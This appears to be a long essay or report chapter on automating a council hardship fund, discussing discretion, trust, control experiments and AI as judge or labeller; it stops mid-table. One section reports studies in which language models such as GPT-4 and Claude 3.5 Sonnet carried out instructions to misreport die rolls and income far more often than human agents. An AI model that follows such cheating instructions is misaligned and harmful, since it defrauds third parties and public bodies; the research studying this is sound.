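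A decision may need a human to answer for it even when it requires little human judgment. When a hospital decides who receives a life-saving treatment, exceptions may be rare if doctors have precise medical criteria that software applies accurately. But a patient who will die without the treatment still has a strong claim to have a doctor take responsibility for the decision and explain it to him.

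In the hardship fund, the need for exceptions is the more important of the two, because households get into trouble in many different ways. The stakes are lower than in a criminal court, though a refusal that leaves children in a freezing flat is still serious. People who receive a payment also rarely mind that nobody deliberated over their claim. The council could therefore let software pay every claim that the table covers and have an officer decide the rest, as some laws already give people a right to human review of certain automated decisions. The officer could help the grandmother, but could no longer refuse a claimant who met the conditions. She could still favour a cousin who did not meet them, so the council would have to check her exceptions. It would also have to give her time to read each file, or she might simply confirm the software's refusals.

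## What happens to trust and character when misconduct is made impossible

Suppose the council's software improved until it paid everyone, including the grandmother, the right amount, and nobody at the council could alter a payment for private reasons. The fund would then have no moral hazard, but some philosophers and lawyers think it would also have lost something valuable. Some of them worry about the officer, who would no longer do right by choice or practise judgement. Others worry about trust, because people can trust only someone who could let them down. These arguments usually combine a claim about what choice, judgement or trust is with a prediction about how people will change, and the claim can be true even if the prediction is false.

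### Doing right without a choice

In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), the state uses aversion therapy to cure Alex, a violent teenager. The chaplain acknowledges that Alex is no longer a wrongdoer, but objects that he is also no longer "a creature capable of moral choice". The doctor replies that he is concerned only with cutting crime.

Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, asks whether regulators invite the chaplain's objection when they use technology to make wrongdoing impossible. People can choose whether to obey a law against trespass, but a password removes that choice. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, suggests that regulation in familiar jurisdictions is moving from law towards this kind of technological management.

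Brownsword accepts only a softened version of the chaplain's view. He finds it plausible that choosing to do right, for the right reason, is better than doing right because of conditioning. But he thinks it goes too far to say that choosing wrong is better than being conditioned to do right, because people have to be alive before they can lead moral lives.

This is hard to deny as a claim about moral credit. An officer who cannot pay her cousin deserves no praise for not paying him. But the claim leaves open how much that credit matters. The officer also loses much less than Alex does, because she can still be honest or dishonest with her friends and the tax office, and her power over claimants always belonged to the council.

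Brownsword considers several compromises and finds a problem with each. Regulators could use technology only to catch wrongdoers, which would leave everyone free to offend. But if detection were nearly certain, most people would obey out of fear, and moral reasons would have little effect on what they did. Close monitoring of the hardship officer would have the same drawback. Regulators could instead prevent only the most serious harms, but that would remove the choice where the reasons for respecting other people are clearest. Or they could protect the victims, perhaps with a very light flak jacket that nobody can take off, so that Alex could still attack people but could not hurt them. The objection is that people learn to do right only if they could also do real wrong. Brownsword admits that he reaches no verdict.

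The underlying prediction is that people who have had no chance to do wrong will behave worse when they get one. Brownsword offers no evidence for it, but a large agency could test it. The agency could randomly assign new officers to work with a fixed table or with discretion for a year, then give them all a task in which they could cheat with little risk. If the officers who had used the table cheated more, the chaplain would have a practical argument as well as a moral one. Experiments on whether distrust reduces effort are relevant to part of the question.

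### Practice in judging

Aristotle thought that people acquire practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, by using it. A person becomes generous by repeatedly giving as a generous person would. When a police charity calls to ask for money for officers' orphans, the person who answers has to weigh whether the caller is reliable, what she can spare this month and which other causes matter more. Managers and officials get a lot of this practice at work, where they decide whom to hire, whom to lend to and how severely to punish. If software takes over these decisions, people may lose the habit of judging, and the loss may spread to their private lives. Philosophers who make this argument accept that the software might decide more fairly than people do.

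The case of Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, shows what is at stake for the official. A man known as Michael had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. The minimum sentence was two years, but Forer gave him eleven months and let him out during the day to work. He completed the sentence and found a new job. But the prosecution appealed, and a higher court ordered the minimum. Forer imposed it and then resigned.

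Forer resigned because the rule kept her from using her judgement, which made the job meaningless to her. That is a real loss, and a public service may suffer if it drives out its most thoughtful judges. But her judgement was still sound when she left, so her case is not evidence that rules weaken judgement.

Applying a rule mechanically does not seem to be an exercise of practical wisdom, but the prediction that judgement declines without use at work could easily be wrong. If software handled the routine claims, the officer would spend more of her time on difficult ones, and her judgement might improve. But a new officer who had never decided an ordinary claim might not recognise an unusual one. Practice can also teach people to judge badly. The overworked officials Lipsky described made thousands of decisions and learned to stereotype their clients.

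Researchers could test the prediction by comparing offices that automate early with similar offices that automate later. Every year, they would give officers in both groups the same difficult files and have experienced assessors mark the answers without knowing where each came from. Testing whether the loss spreads to private life would be much harder, because there is no agreed measure of how wisely people treat their families.

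### Reasons that outsiders cannot check

A council that keeps an officer for unusual claims will probably ask her to explain each exception. Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that this can damage the judgement the council is paying for. Experienced people often act on reasons they cannot explain to outsiders. A good paediatrician can glance at a baby's colour, its movements and the way it meets her eye, and tell that it needs urgent attention. If she may act only on reasons a layman can check, she has to reason like a beginner.

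Nguyen builds on a 2002 warning by the philosopher Onora O'Neill that demands for transparency encourage people to invent acceptable reasons for what they were going to do anyway. He thinks the effects can go further. Suppose the hardship officer visits a man and senses that he is too proud to admit how little he is eating. At first she might pay him and write down some other reason. Once auditors start checking her reasons against documents, she can pay only people whose need appears on paper, though she can still use her judgement to choose among them. Eventually she might stop looking for anything that isn't on paper. Nguyen calls these stages deception, limitation and guidance.

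Nguyen has evidence that the last stage occurs. When *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking American law schools, administrators weighed the rankings against other things they valued. Within a decade, most of them seemed to treat the rankings as their main goal, according to research by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder that Nguyen cites. The US State Department rated other countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would score worse on that measure.

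This prediction therefore has more support than the previous two. But most of the evidence concerns published scores, and an auditor who reads an officer's reasons may have a milder effect. Researchers could require some officers to justify exceptions to a lay panel, others to fellow officers, and a third group to nobody. They would need to compare both how well the payments matched need and how many went to the officers' cousins, because Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption. He says that "corruption and the genuine pursuit of subtle goodness" are very hard for a non-expert to tell apart, and this difficulty also helps explain why moral hazard is hard to remove.

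Review by other experts reduces the problem, but the public then has to trust the reviewers. Nguyen thinks surveillance is most justified where the people being watched are likely to be corrupt and the overseers are careful and well-intentioned. He also favours it where experts lack some of the expertise they need. For example, the developers of COMPAS, a system that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, had to choose between conceptions of fairness, and there is little reason to think machine-learning specialists know more about fairness than other people.

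Nguyen's 2026 book *The Score* extends the argument to measurement in general. *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from the book, describes how a number can hide a choice of values. Professional wine scorers taste without food because food would make their scores less consistent. The scores may be consistent, but somebody first had to decide that consistency mattered more than how a wine goes with dinner. Winemakers then began producing strongly flavoured wines that score well but do little for a meal.

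According to the excerpt, large-scale measurement works when the quality being measured is stable from one context to another, people can count it mechanically, and counting it doesn't involve a value decision. A driver's speed meets these conditions. A claimant's income roughly meets them, but the urgency of his need does not, which is another reason to let software check income and leave urgency to the officer.

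Nguyen does not want to abolish metrics. 99% Invisible's *The Score* reports his story about New York's police, in which counting arrests and closed cases at first exposed corruption and bias. Later, officers learned to improve their figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. He admits he learned the story from the television drama *The Wire*, so it is more an illustration than evidence. It still suggests a council might benefit from a new measure for a few years and then need to change it.

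### Trust and the power to betray

The philosopher Annette Baier gave the best-known account of why trust needs some freedom to do harm. In *Trust and Antitrust*, she starts from the fact that people cannot guard everything they care about. She cannot always watch her stamp collection, for example, so she must sometimes leave it with somebody else. As a first approximation, she defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) adds that people can accept this vulnerability without doing so deliberately or having imagined a betrayal.

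In her lectures *Trust*, Baier describes trusting as being willing to give others discretionary powers in matters that concern us. If she locks her stamps in a safe that her neighbour cannot open, she may be confident that he will not steal them, but she is relying on the safe. To trust him with the stamps, she has to leave him able to take them. *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an article from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, quotes her conclusion that an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not trust anybody. A council that could see and control everything its officer did would likewise be unable to trust the officer.

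So if a system makes betrayal impossible, there is nothing left to trust the officer with, although claimants may still have to trust the system's designers. This follows from what trust is, and no experiment could refute it. But it does not show that the fund needs this kind of trust. The man with the broken heating may never have trusted the officer. He was vulnerable to her because he was cold and had nowhere else to apply, which is different from accepting the vulnerability. And when the council trusts its officer, the claimants bear most of the loss if she betrays that trust.

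Baier saw a place for less demanding arrangements. In a passage that Nguyen quotes, she describes contracts as a way for strangers who are suspicious of each other to cooperate with very little vulnerability. Claimants and officers are usually strangers, so a published table of payments may suit them better than a relationship modelled on friendship.

The prediction is that people who seldom need to trust officials will become less trusting, or that officials whom nobody trusts will become less trustworthy. The opposite is also possible, since the research on Swedish and American taxes found that people trusted institutions more where authorities applied clear rules consistently. If a country introduced automated payments in some districts before others, researchers could ask claimants in both groups of districts whether they trusted the council, its staff and people in general. The questions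 would need to be separate, because people might come to trust the council more while giving less thought to its staff.

### Who pays for other people's virtue

These arguments lead to a dilemma that resembles an old problem in theology: why a good and all-powerful God allows evil. One answer is that free will is valuable enough to justify the harm people do with it. If machines came to make better decisions than people, societies would face a similar choice between less evil and more moral agency. The human choice is easier in some ways, because people could hand over only some kinds of decisions and could later take them back. They have already done something similar with courts, which decide disputes that the parties might otherwise settle by revenge.

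Evidence can show how much harm machines prevent in each field and whether the people who work with them stop feeling responsible, but it cannot determine how much harm society should accept to preserve moral agency.

The best reply to the defenders of agency is that other people are harmed when an official misuses her freedom. If the officer refuses a man out of spite, he goes without heating so that she can keep the chance to do better next time, and he never agreed to that. Brownsword has critics of the chaplain make a similar reply, asking how the reformers would feel if they finally set Alex on the right road and another young thug promptly chose him as his first victim.

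I find this reply decisive against leaving officials free to abuse people so that the officials can become virtuous.

It has less force where claimants would benefit from the officer's freedom. Patients accept treatment from trainee surgeons because a senior surgeon supervises, and because hospitals will need experienced surgeons later. Similarly, if officers who never decide claims become worse at spotting people like the grandmother, future claimants will be harmed. Nguyen's argument also still holds, since a claimant whose need does not show on paper is worse off when the officer stops looking for it.

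The reply also assumes that the automated system does less harm than the officials it replaces. In the interview *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, Mounk argues that American admissions tests disadvantage some groups, but less than alternatives such as personal statements, for which rich families can hire tutors. Critics and supporters of a table should likewise compare the officers a council can actually hire with the software it can actually buy.

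### Where discretion is worth its risks

These arguments for discretion are strongest in practices such as teaching, psychotherapy and the arts, where much of the value lies in the relationship or in judgements that outsiders cannot easily check. They do not justify keeping discretion everywhere. A pupil whose teacher follows a script may get accurate lessons but misses the chance to learn from someone who notices what puzzles him. A school should still prevent serious abuse by any means that works, because no pupil should bear that risk for the sake of trust.

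The arguments about trust and character are weak when applied to speeding fines and routine tax returns. Few drivers want a relationship of trust with the person who fines them, and these decisions give officials little useful practice in judgement. Criminal sentencing is a harder case because it needs the kind of judgement that Forer showed, but a defendant cannot choose another judge if his own is corrupt or prejudiced. Limits on sentences and a real right of appeal are therefore easier to justify than full discretion or none.

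In the hardship fund, the council could let the officer keep using her judgement without her mistakes harming claimants. Each week she could decide a sample of routine claims before seeing the software's answers, while the software's decisions determined the payments. This resembles Brownsword's flak jacket, and it would do little for her honesty, since she could not profit from a dishonest answer. But it would give her practice with ordinary cases, and a colleague could review any claim on which she and the software disagreed.

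## Experiments on control, delegation and attitudes

Defenders of discretion predict that officials will become less trustworthy if they are not trusted. Since 2006, economists have tested a narrow version of this prediction with games in which one player can restrict another's choices. In more recent experiments, researchers have studied whether people behave worse when they instruct a machine than when they act themselves, and how the public judges what the machine does. Most participants were students or online volunteers, and the sums at stake were small.

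### The hidden costs of control

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired a principal who had no points with an agent who had 120. The agent could give up as many points as he liked, and the principal received two for each. If the agent gave 40, both ended with 80. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

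Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when she left them free. With a minimum of 10, 57 per cent did so, and principals earned more on average by not imposing it. If agents were purely selfish, a minimum would always help the principal, because they would otherwise give nothing. Most of the agents who gave less said, when asked how they felt about the minimum, that they saw it as a sign of distrust.

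The lowest minimum reduced giving the most. *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control* (Burdin, Halliday and Landini, 2018) recalculated the averages from the original data. Agents with no minimum gave 12.9 points more than agents under a minimum of 5, and 5.5 more than agents under a minimum of 10. With a minimum of 20, the difference was only 1.3 points and could easily have been chance. A low minimum still signals distrust, but it makes a selfish agent give only slightly more. By the same logic, if a council required its hardship officer to read at least the first page of every file, it would offend a conscientious officer and gain almost nothing from a lazy one.

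Later experiments have confirmed that many agents react badly to control, but not that control usually leaves the principal worse off. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the game in 2012. Burdin and colleagues report that 41 to 45 per cent of agents in these replications gave less when controlled, but that this loss did not outweigh what the principals gained from the minimum. In their own replication, with 38 pairs of students at the University of Massachusetts, agents gave an average of 21.2 points when free and 17.5 under a minimum of 10. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, −0.7 to 8.2 points, includes both zero and the original difference of 5.5, so this replication is too small to contradict the first result.

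The averages conceal opposite reactions among agents in the Massachusetts experiment. When a minimum was imposed, 42 per cent of agents gave about 19 points, compared with 36 when free to choose. Another 37 per cent gave about 12 points with the minimum and 2 without it. The rest gave the same amount either way. Whether control benefits a principal therefore depends on how many agents of each kind the principal has. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) cites research by Holger Herz and Christian Zihlmann which found that intrinsically motivated workers reduced their performance most when monitored. An agency that tightens its rules to restrain its worst officers may get less work from its best ones.

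The effects of control also depend on the setting. In 2020, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer compared the game in a laboratory and online. Online, control worked significantly better, agents rewarded a principal's trust less, and principals earned the most by choosing the highest available level of control. Outside the laboratory, Landry, Lange and colleagues found little support for the harmful effects of explicit incentives reported in laboratory experiments. Their paper, *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, used data from nearly 3,000 households.

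Agents' reactions also depend on how the principal introduces the restriction. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite a 2011 experiment by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic in which the hidden costs vanished when agents saw the monitoring as legitimate. In other games, the hidden costs disappeared when the minimum applied to both players, and shrank when the restriction was an impersonal rule set in advance for every agent. These results are encouraging for the caps that the delegation models recommend. A council that publishes one cap for all its officers will probably lose less goodwill than one that caps only the officer it suspects.

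### Control by an outsider or an algorithm

An agent who gives less under a minimum might be punishing the principal for her distrust, or might simply dislike losing a choice. To separate these explanations, Burdin and colleagues added a third player, who decided whether to impose the minimum and received a fixed fee whatever the agent did. If agents dislike losing a choice, they should react just as badly when the third player imposes the minimum.

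| Who decides on the minimum | Average gift with a minimum of 10 | Average gift without a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| A neutral outsider | 18.0 | 12.9 |

Agents gave about the same under a minimum whether the principal or the outsider had imposed it. When the principal left them free, many gave generously, but when the outsider did, only 2 of 53 agents gave more than they would have given under the minimum. Burdin and colleagues conclude that agents reward trust rather than punish distrust. They also gave the agents a psychological questionnaire and found no link between how much agents valued autonomy and how badly they reacted to control. The evidence is thin, since the experiment compared 38 agents with 53, and a gap this large between the free agents would arise by chance about four times in a hundred.

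If the result holds, it weakens one argument for discretion in public offices. The principal in the game prompted the agent's generosity by risking her own money. Councillors who trust their hardship officer mostly put claimants at risk, not themselves, so they are more like the outsider than the principal. Their trust may therefore prompt little extra effort from the officer. A supervisor who had to answer personally for the officer's mistakes might get more.

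Dorner and Fellner-Röhling tested whether people respond differently when an algorithm imposes the control. Agents had 90 seconds to move up to 50 sliders to their exact midpoints, and earned 12 points, or 6 cents, for each success. In some rounds, they earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number correctly, which was 4, 13 or 26 depending on the group. The principal decided whether to apply the minimum in some principal-agent pairs, while an algorithm decided on her behalf in others.

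Among the 115 agents whose principal made the decision, control improved performance, and a higher minimum did no harm. Among the 129 agents for whom the algorithm decided, control did not improve performance, even though they had the same money at stake. Afterwards, each agent received 100 points and could send some of them to the principal. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the principal decided how much to return. Agents whom a human principal had controlled were less likely to send anything, a sign that control had made some of them less trusting.

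Of these games, this one comes closest to testing the philosophers' prediction about trust, and the result partly supports that prediction. But it measures whether the agents went on to trust their principal, not whether they became less honest. The comparison between human and algorithm is also limited, because the algorithm was in effect a coin toss, whereas human principals chose when to impose the minimum, perhaps in response to the agent's work in the previous round. An algorithm that responded to an agent's work might affect him more.

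Evidence from real workplaces is no more favourable to machine evaluation. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite three recent meta-analyses of automated monitoring, which found more stress but no consistent improvement in performance. Few of the underlying studies followed workers over time. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite research in which workers got better at what their employer monitored and worse at what it did not, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts.

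In all these games, the agent decides how much to give or how hard to work, and nobody has to judge another person's case. A hardship officer under strict control might read more files but still misjudge them, or might resent the council but take just as much care over claimants. The games can show that control affects goodwill towards the person who imposes it, but not whether it improves officers' decisions.

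### Instructing a machine

If the council replaces its officer with software, it relies less on her goodwill and more on the designer's honesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people in something like the designer's position. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

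Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and received one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report for them. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways, all of which are also available to the designer of an automated system. They wrote a rule for each possible roll, chose the examples the program would learn from, or set a goal on a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

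| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By writing explicit rules for a machine | about 75% |
| By choosing its training data | about 50% |
| By setting its goal | 12–16% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. To cheat with a rule, a participant has to write an instruction to report a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, he only has to express an interest in profit, and the machine generates the false reports. The researchers had expected rule-writers to be about as honest as people who reported in person, so the fall to 75 per cent surprised them. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did so, whichever method they had. Those who delegated cheated at much the same rates as before.

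The figure for the dial may exaggerate the dishonesty. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Someone who set it at random would do so one time in seven (14 per cent), which is about the share they observed. Some participants may also have avoided both ends of the scale out of habit. But random choice cannot explain all the cheating, because between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit, compared with the one in six expected by chance. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. So people probably cheat more when they set a goal than when they write a rule, but how much more is uncertain.

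Coglianese, like Mökander and Schroeder, claims that automation is good for accountability because somebody has to state the objective. Participants with the dial did state an objective, but most of them still chose one that made the machine misreport. But they were anonymous, and nobody published their choices. If a stated objective keeps designers honest, it is probably because other people can read it. A council that distrusts its designer should therefore publish the goal and prefer explicit rules where it can, since people seem more reluctant to write a dishonest rule than to set a goal that leads to dishonesty.

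The participants also kept the money. Someone who designs software for a council seldom receives the payments it withholds, and is more likely to want simple code or a satisfied finance department. The experiment shows that vague instructions make people less honest when they have something to gain, but not how often designers are in that position.

Designers now often instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which might leave as much room for vagueness as the dial. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About 25 per cent said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among those who wrote rules. Independent readers thought 40 per cent had, so either some writers understated what they wanted or the readers saw dishonesty in innocent phrases. Requests for cheating were not significantly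 more common in the instructions for the chatbot than in those for the human.

In a second version of the experiment, which involved taxes, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85 per cent. The difference is small for one person but would add up across a national tax system.

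### Subordinates who refuse

Human and machine agents differed far more in how they carried out these instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and paid them a bonus for following the writer's wishes. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other.

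In the tax experiment, 26 per cent of human agents complied with instructions to declare nothing, while GPT-4 complied 61 per cent of the time. Humans and GPT-4 refused outright equally often, each declaring the full income in 35 per cent of cases. The remaining 39 per cent of human agents declared part of the income, which GPT-4 did only 4 per cent of the time. The humans often softened an order they disliked, as the New York prosecutor did when he charged addicts with lesser crimes.

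These results give some support to Schmitz and Bryson's worry that a bureaucracy staffed by software would be less able to resist a bad instruction. But the human check was far from reliable. More than four in ten people carried out a fully dishonest die-roll order for a small bonus, and none of them had a boss who could dismiss them for refusing. A hardship officer whose manager told them to reject every tenth claim would be under much more pressure. Officers' independence is also a drawback for the council, because they can use it to soften honest orders.

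Köbis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 on the die-roll task. Llama complied with 79 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions and the other models with 98 per cent. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and are generations behind current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an AI agent would do today. More recent tests of AI conduct are better evidence of that. The results for human agents are not outdated in the same way.

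The researchers then tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that inaccurate reporting of the rolls is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting them. They placed each warning either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. For GPT-4, any of these warnings made honest reporting the most common response. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message.

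That is an awkward place for a safeguard, because the would-be cheat writes that part of the instructions. The researchers could add their warning automatically after the participant had finished. A council would also have to add its prohibition where the designer could not delete it, and would need to know in advance which abuses to prohibit. A general appeal to integrity had little effect on the newer models.

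People may also select dishonest agents without giving them any instructions. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A council could similarly buy the screening software that led to the lowest payouts in other cities, without asking why they were low.

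A participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls. The task is still informative despite the small stakes, since studies that Köbis and colleagues cite found that people who cheat in it are also more likely to dodge fares, misbehave at school or deceive customers. It works best for comparing conditions, such as a rule and a dial. It cannot predict how many designers in a public body would cheat, because they might gain much more and could also lose their jobs. The 95 per cent honesty rate for people who reported in person also depends on the set-up. Participants saw the rolls on a screen, where the researchers could in principle check them, and people tend to be more honest in this version than when they roll a die in private.

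### How people judge human and machine deciders

The public may judge a decision differently depending on who made it. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave 5,904 people in the United States short descriptions of an action and its result. They randomly assigned participants to read that either a person or a machine had acted, so any consistent difference in the answers came from who had acted.

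Across dozens of these experiments, people judged machines mainly by the harm they caused, but judged humans by their intentions as well. They were more willing to excuse an accident when a human caused it. This suggests that automation would make harmful decisions harder to excuse, even as it removed suspicion about the decision-maker's motives. If the officer refused the grandmother whose grandchildren were sleeping in an unheated flat, people might ask whether the officer had meant well, and forgive the refusal if so. If software refused her, they would probably consider only the harm to the family, and the council could not excuse the decision by saying that nobody had intended that harm.

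In scenarios about unfairness in hiring, university admissions and promotion, by contrast, participants condemned a biased human more than a machine that made the same decision. They also gave a human more credit for correcting a bias. Hidalgo and colleagues attribute the harsher judgement of humans mostly to the intentions people read into their actions. It is reasonable to blame prejudice more than a faulty dataset. But the rejected applicant loses the same job either way, and a company may be slower to fix biased software if it provokes less anger than a biased manager. Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them, and a milder public reaction to unfair software would give them another reason to do so.

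In these experiments, participants still assigned responsibility when work was delegated to an AI system, and they tended to place it higher up the chain of command. This fits the republican view that claimants should hold the council to account for its software. It gives less support to the hope that the public will blame the contractor.

Participants' preference for human or machine observers varied with the setting. They disliked a machine more than a person for monitoring school attendance, disliked a person more at an airport terminal, and made no distinction for cameras in a shopping mall. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) note that researchers have recently disputed the idea that people are reluctant to use algorithms by default. They study the choice to use an algorithm as a trade in which someone gives up control of a decision for a better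 result.

Claimants at the hardship fund have little control to give up, because somebody else decides in any case. Automation would remove their chance to plead with the officer. It is therefore risky to apply findings about people's own decisions to claimants. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future than delegate it. That shows that people like to keep their own choices, but it does not show whom they would want to judge them.

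Workers who are already managed by software have mixed feelings about it. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite a 2025 survey of people who find work through online platforms. Algorithmic management reduced their emotional trust in the platform, because they felt that it did not care about them. It also increased their trust in other ways, by giving them flexibility and keeping human managers from interfering. The second reaction resembles the republican case for automation, since these workers valued not having to please a boss. Their answers are more informative than the reactions of people who have only read about such a system in a story, because these workers had experienced it, although people who hated the platform may already have left.

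Hidalgo and colleagues defend their use of stories by arguing that most people will encounter machines' decisions through the news. That makes the stories useful for predicting a public scandal, but less useful for predicting how a claimant will feel about his own refusal. The answers also predate the spread of chatbots into everyday life. The researchers also found that one well-known result was fragile. In an earlier study, people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train to kill one miner instead of four, and blamed a robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues put the same questions to 200 people, they found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in that direction.

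An agency could learn more by letting real claimants choose between the officer and the table. It could tell them how often each had made mistakes, and have them choose before anyone looked at their forms. Some might accept more mistakes in return for a hearing, as the offenders in Mandeep Dhami's account said they would. The agency should look at who chose each option as well as the totals, because claimants the officer favours, such as her cousin, have good reason to choose her, while those from a part of town she dislikes have good reason to choose the table.

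## Tests of AI systems as judges and evaluators

Suppose the council gave its hardship claims to an AI system that read each file and decided as an officer would. Unlike the table of payments, the system would have some discretion in weighing each case, and the council would need to know what influenced its decisions.

### Sympathy and precedent

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters had written four versions of the case, varying how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Comparing the judges' decisions across versions shows whether each factor influenced them.

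A judge who applied the law strictly would follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's character. But in the original experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn found that human judges upheld the lower court 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other, while the weak precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and how sympathetic the defendant was did not affect its decisions. Law students had responded much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran changed the model's instructions to try to make it behave more like the judges, without success.

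In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character, so anyone who read only the opinions would have thought that they had decided the case on the law. The judges may not have known what had influenced them. Either way, the result makes it seem less likely that human judges will give their real reasons, as Tasioulas hopes they will.

A Washington Post columnist, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the result shows either that human judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom. The contrast with the students suggests that judges acquire this habit through experience, but experience can make people indulgent as well as wise. Sympathy may be a good reason for a lighter sentence, but it is a poor guide to a question of law. Aristotle's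 idea of equity would not justify relying on sympathy there, because equity follows the lawmaker's purpose.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judges instead of trying to reproduce everything they do. Their experiment gives the hardship council some reassurance about claimants who weep. It provides little evidence about moral hazard, because neither the judges nor the model stood to gain from the verdict.

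### Correct answers and average ones

In follow-up work, the two researchers asked a newer GPT model to decide which American state's law applied to a dispute over a road accident. Depending on where the case was heard, the court had to use either a firm rule or a looser standard. Human judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, as lawyers would expect, though the difference could have been due to chance. The model made no mistakes under either the rule or the standard, while the judges made some under both.

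This weakens the view that software can handle rules but not standards. Still, the question was technical and had a legally correct answer. If the model had to decide whether the fund exists to prevent cold or to prevent debt, nobody could mark its answer the same way.

Researchers have the same difficulty with criminal sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as a benchmark and finds that every model tested came closer to it than the judges did. The article infers that the models are closer to any plausible correct sentence, which does not follow. Suppose three judges impose two, four and nine years for the same crime, an average of five. By this benchmark, a model that chose five would look more accurate than all three judges. But if the correct sentence was two years, two of the judges were closer to it than the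 model. The finding is good evidence that models could reduce what Sunstein calls noise, but a model that matches the average would also reproduce any harshness the judges share.

Rewording a question can also change a language model's answer. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi found this when he asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each in 2,000 different wordings. A judge who may choose the wording therefore keeps some discretion while appearing to have given it up. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that language models make judging more objective. A council could reduce the judge's discretion by fixing and publishing one wording in advance, although whoever wrote it would then have some influence over every claim.

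### Who decides which answer is better

Training also gives a language model priorities. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people who compare the answers exercise discretion much as judges do.

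In one example, a user who feels tired asks a chatbot for health advice. The labeller may want the answer to be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing anxiety. These principles are all reasonable, but the best answer depends on which one the labeller puts first.

Buyl and colleagues sort pairs of answers by which answer each principle on a list favours. If at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, there is a consensus and the labeller has nothing to decide. If principles favour different answers, the labeller has to choose between them. If no principle favours either answer, the labeller can choose freely, but nobody can use the list to explain the choice. The researchers applied 21 principles to two public collections of human choices, one from the AI company Anthropic and the other PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs.

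More surprisingly, labellers often chose against a consensus among the principles, doing so in 28.9 per cent of such cases in Anthropic's collection and 14.4 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. They used GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favoured, so a labeller might have disagreed with GPT-4o about what counts as cruelty, or relied on a sensible principle missing from the list. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, as one would expect, since the consensus was based on its own judgements.

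The researchers then compared how people and models ranked the principles when they conflicted. On their scale, identical rankings score 0 per cent, fully reversed rankings score 100 per cent, and unrelated rankings would score about 50 per cent.

| Compared with the human labellers in Anthropic's collection | Difference in ranking |
|---|---|
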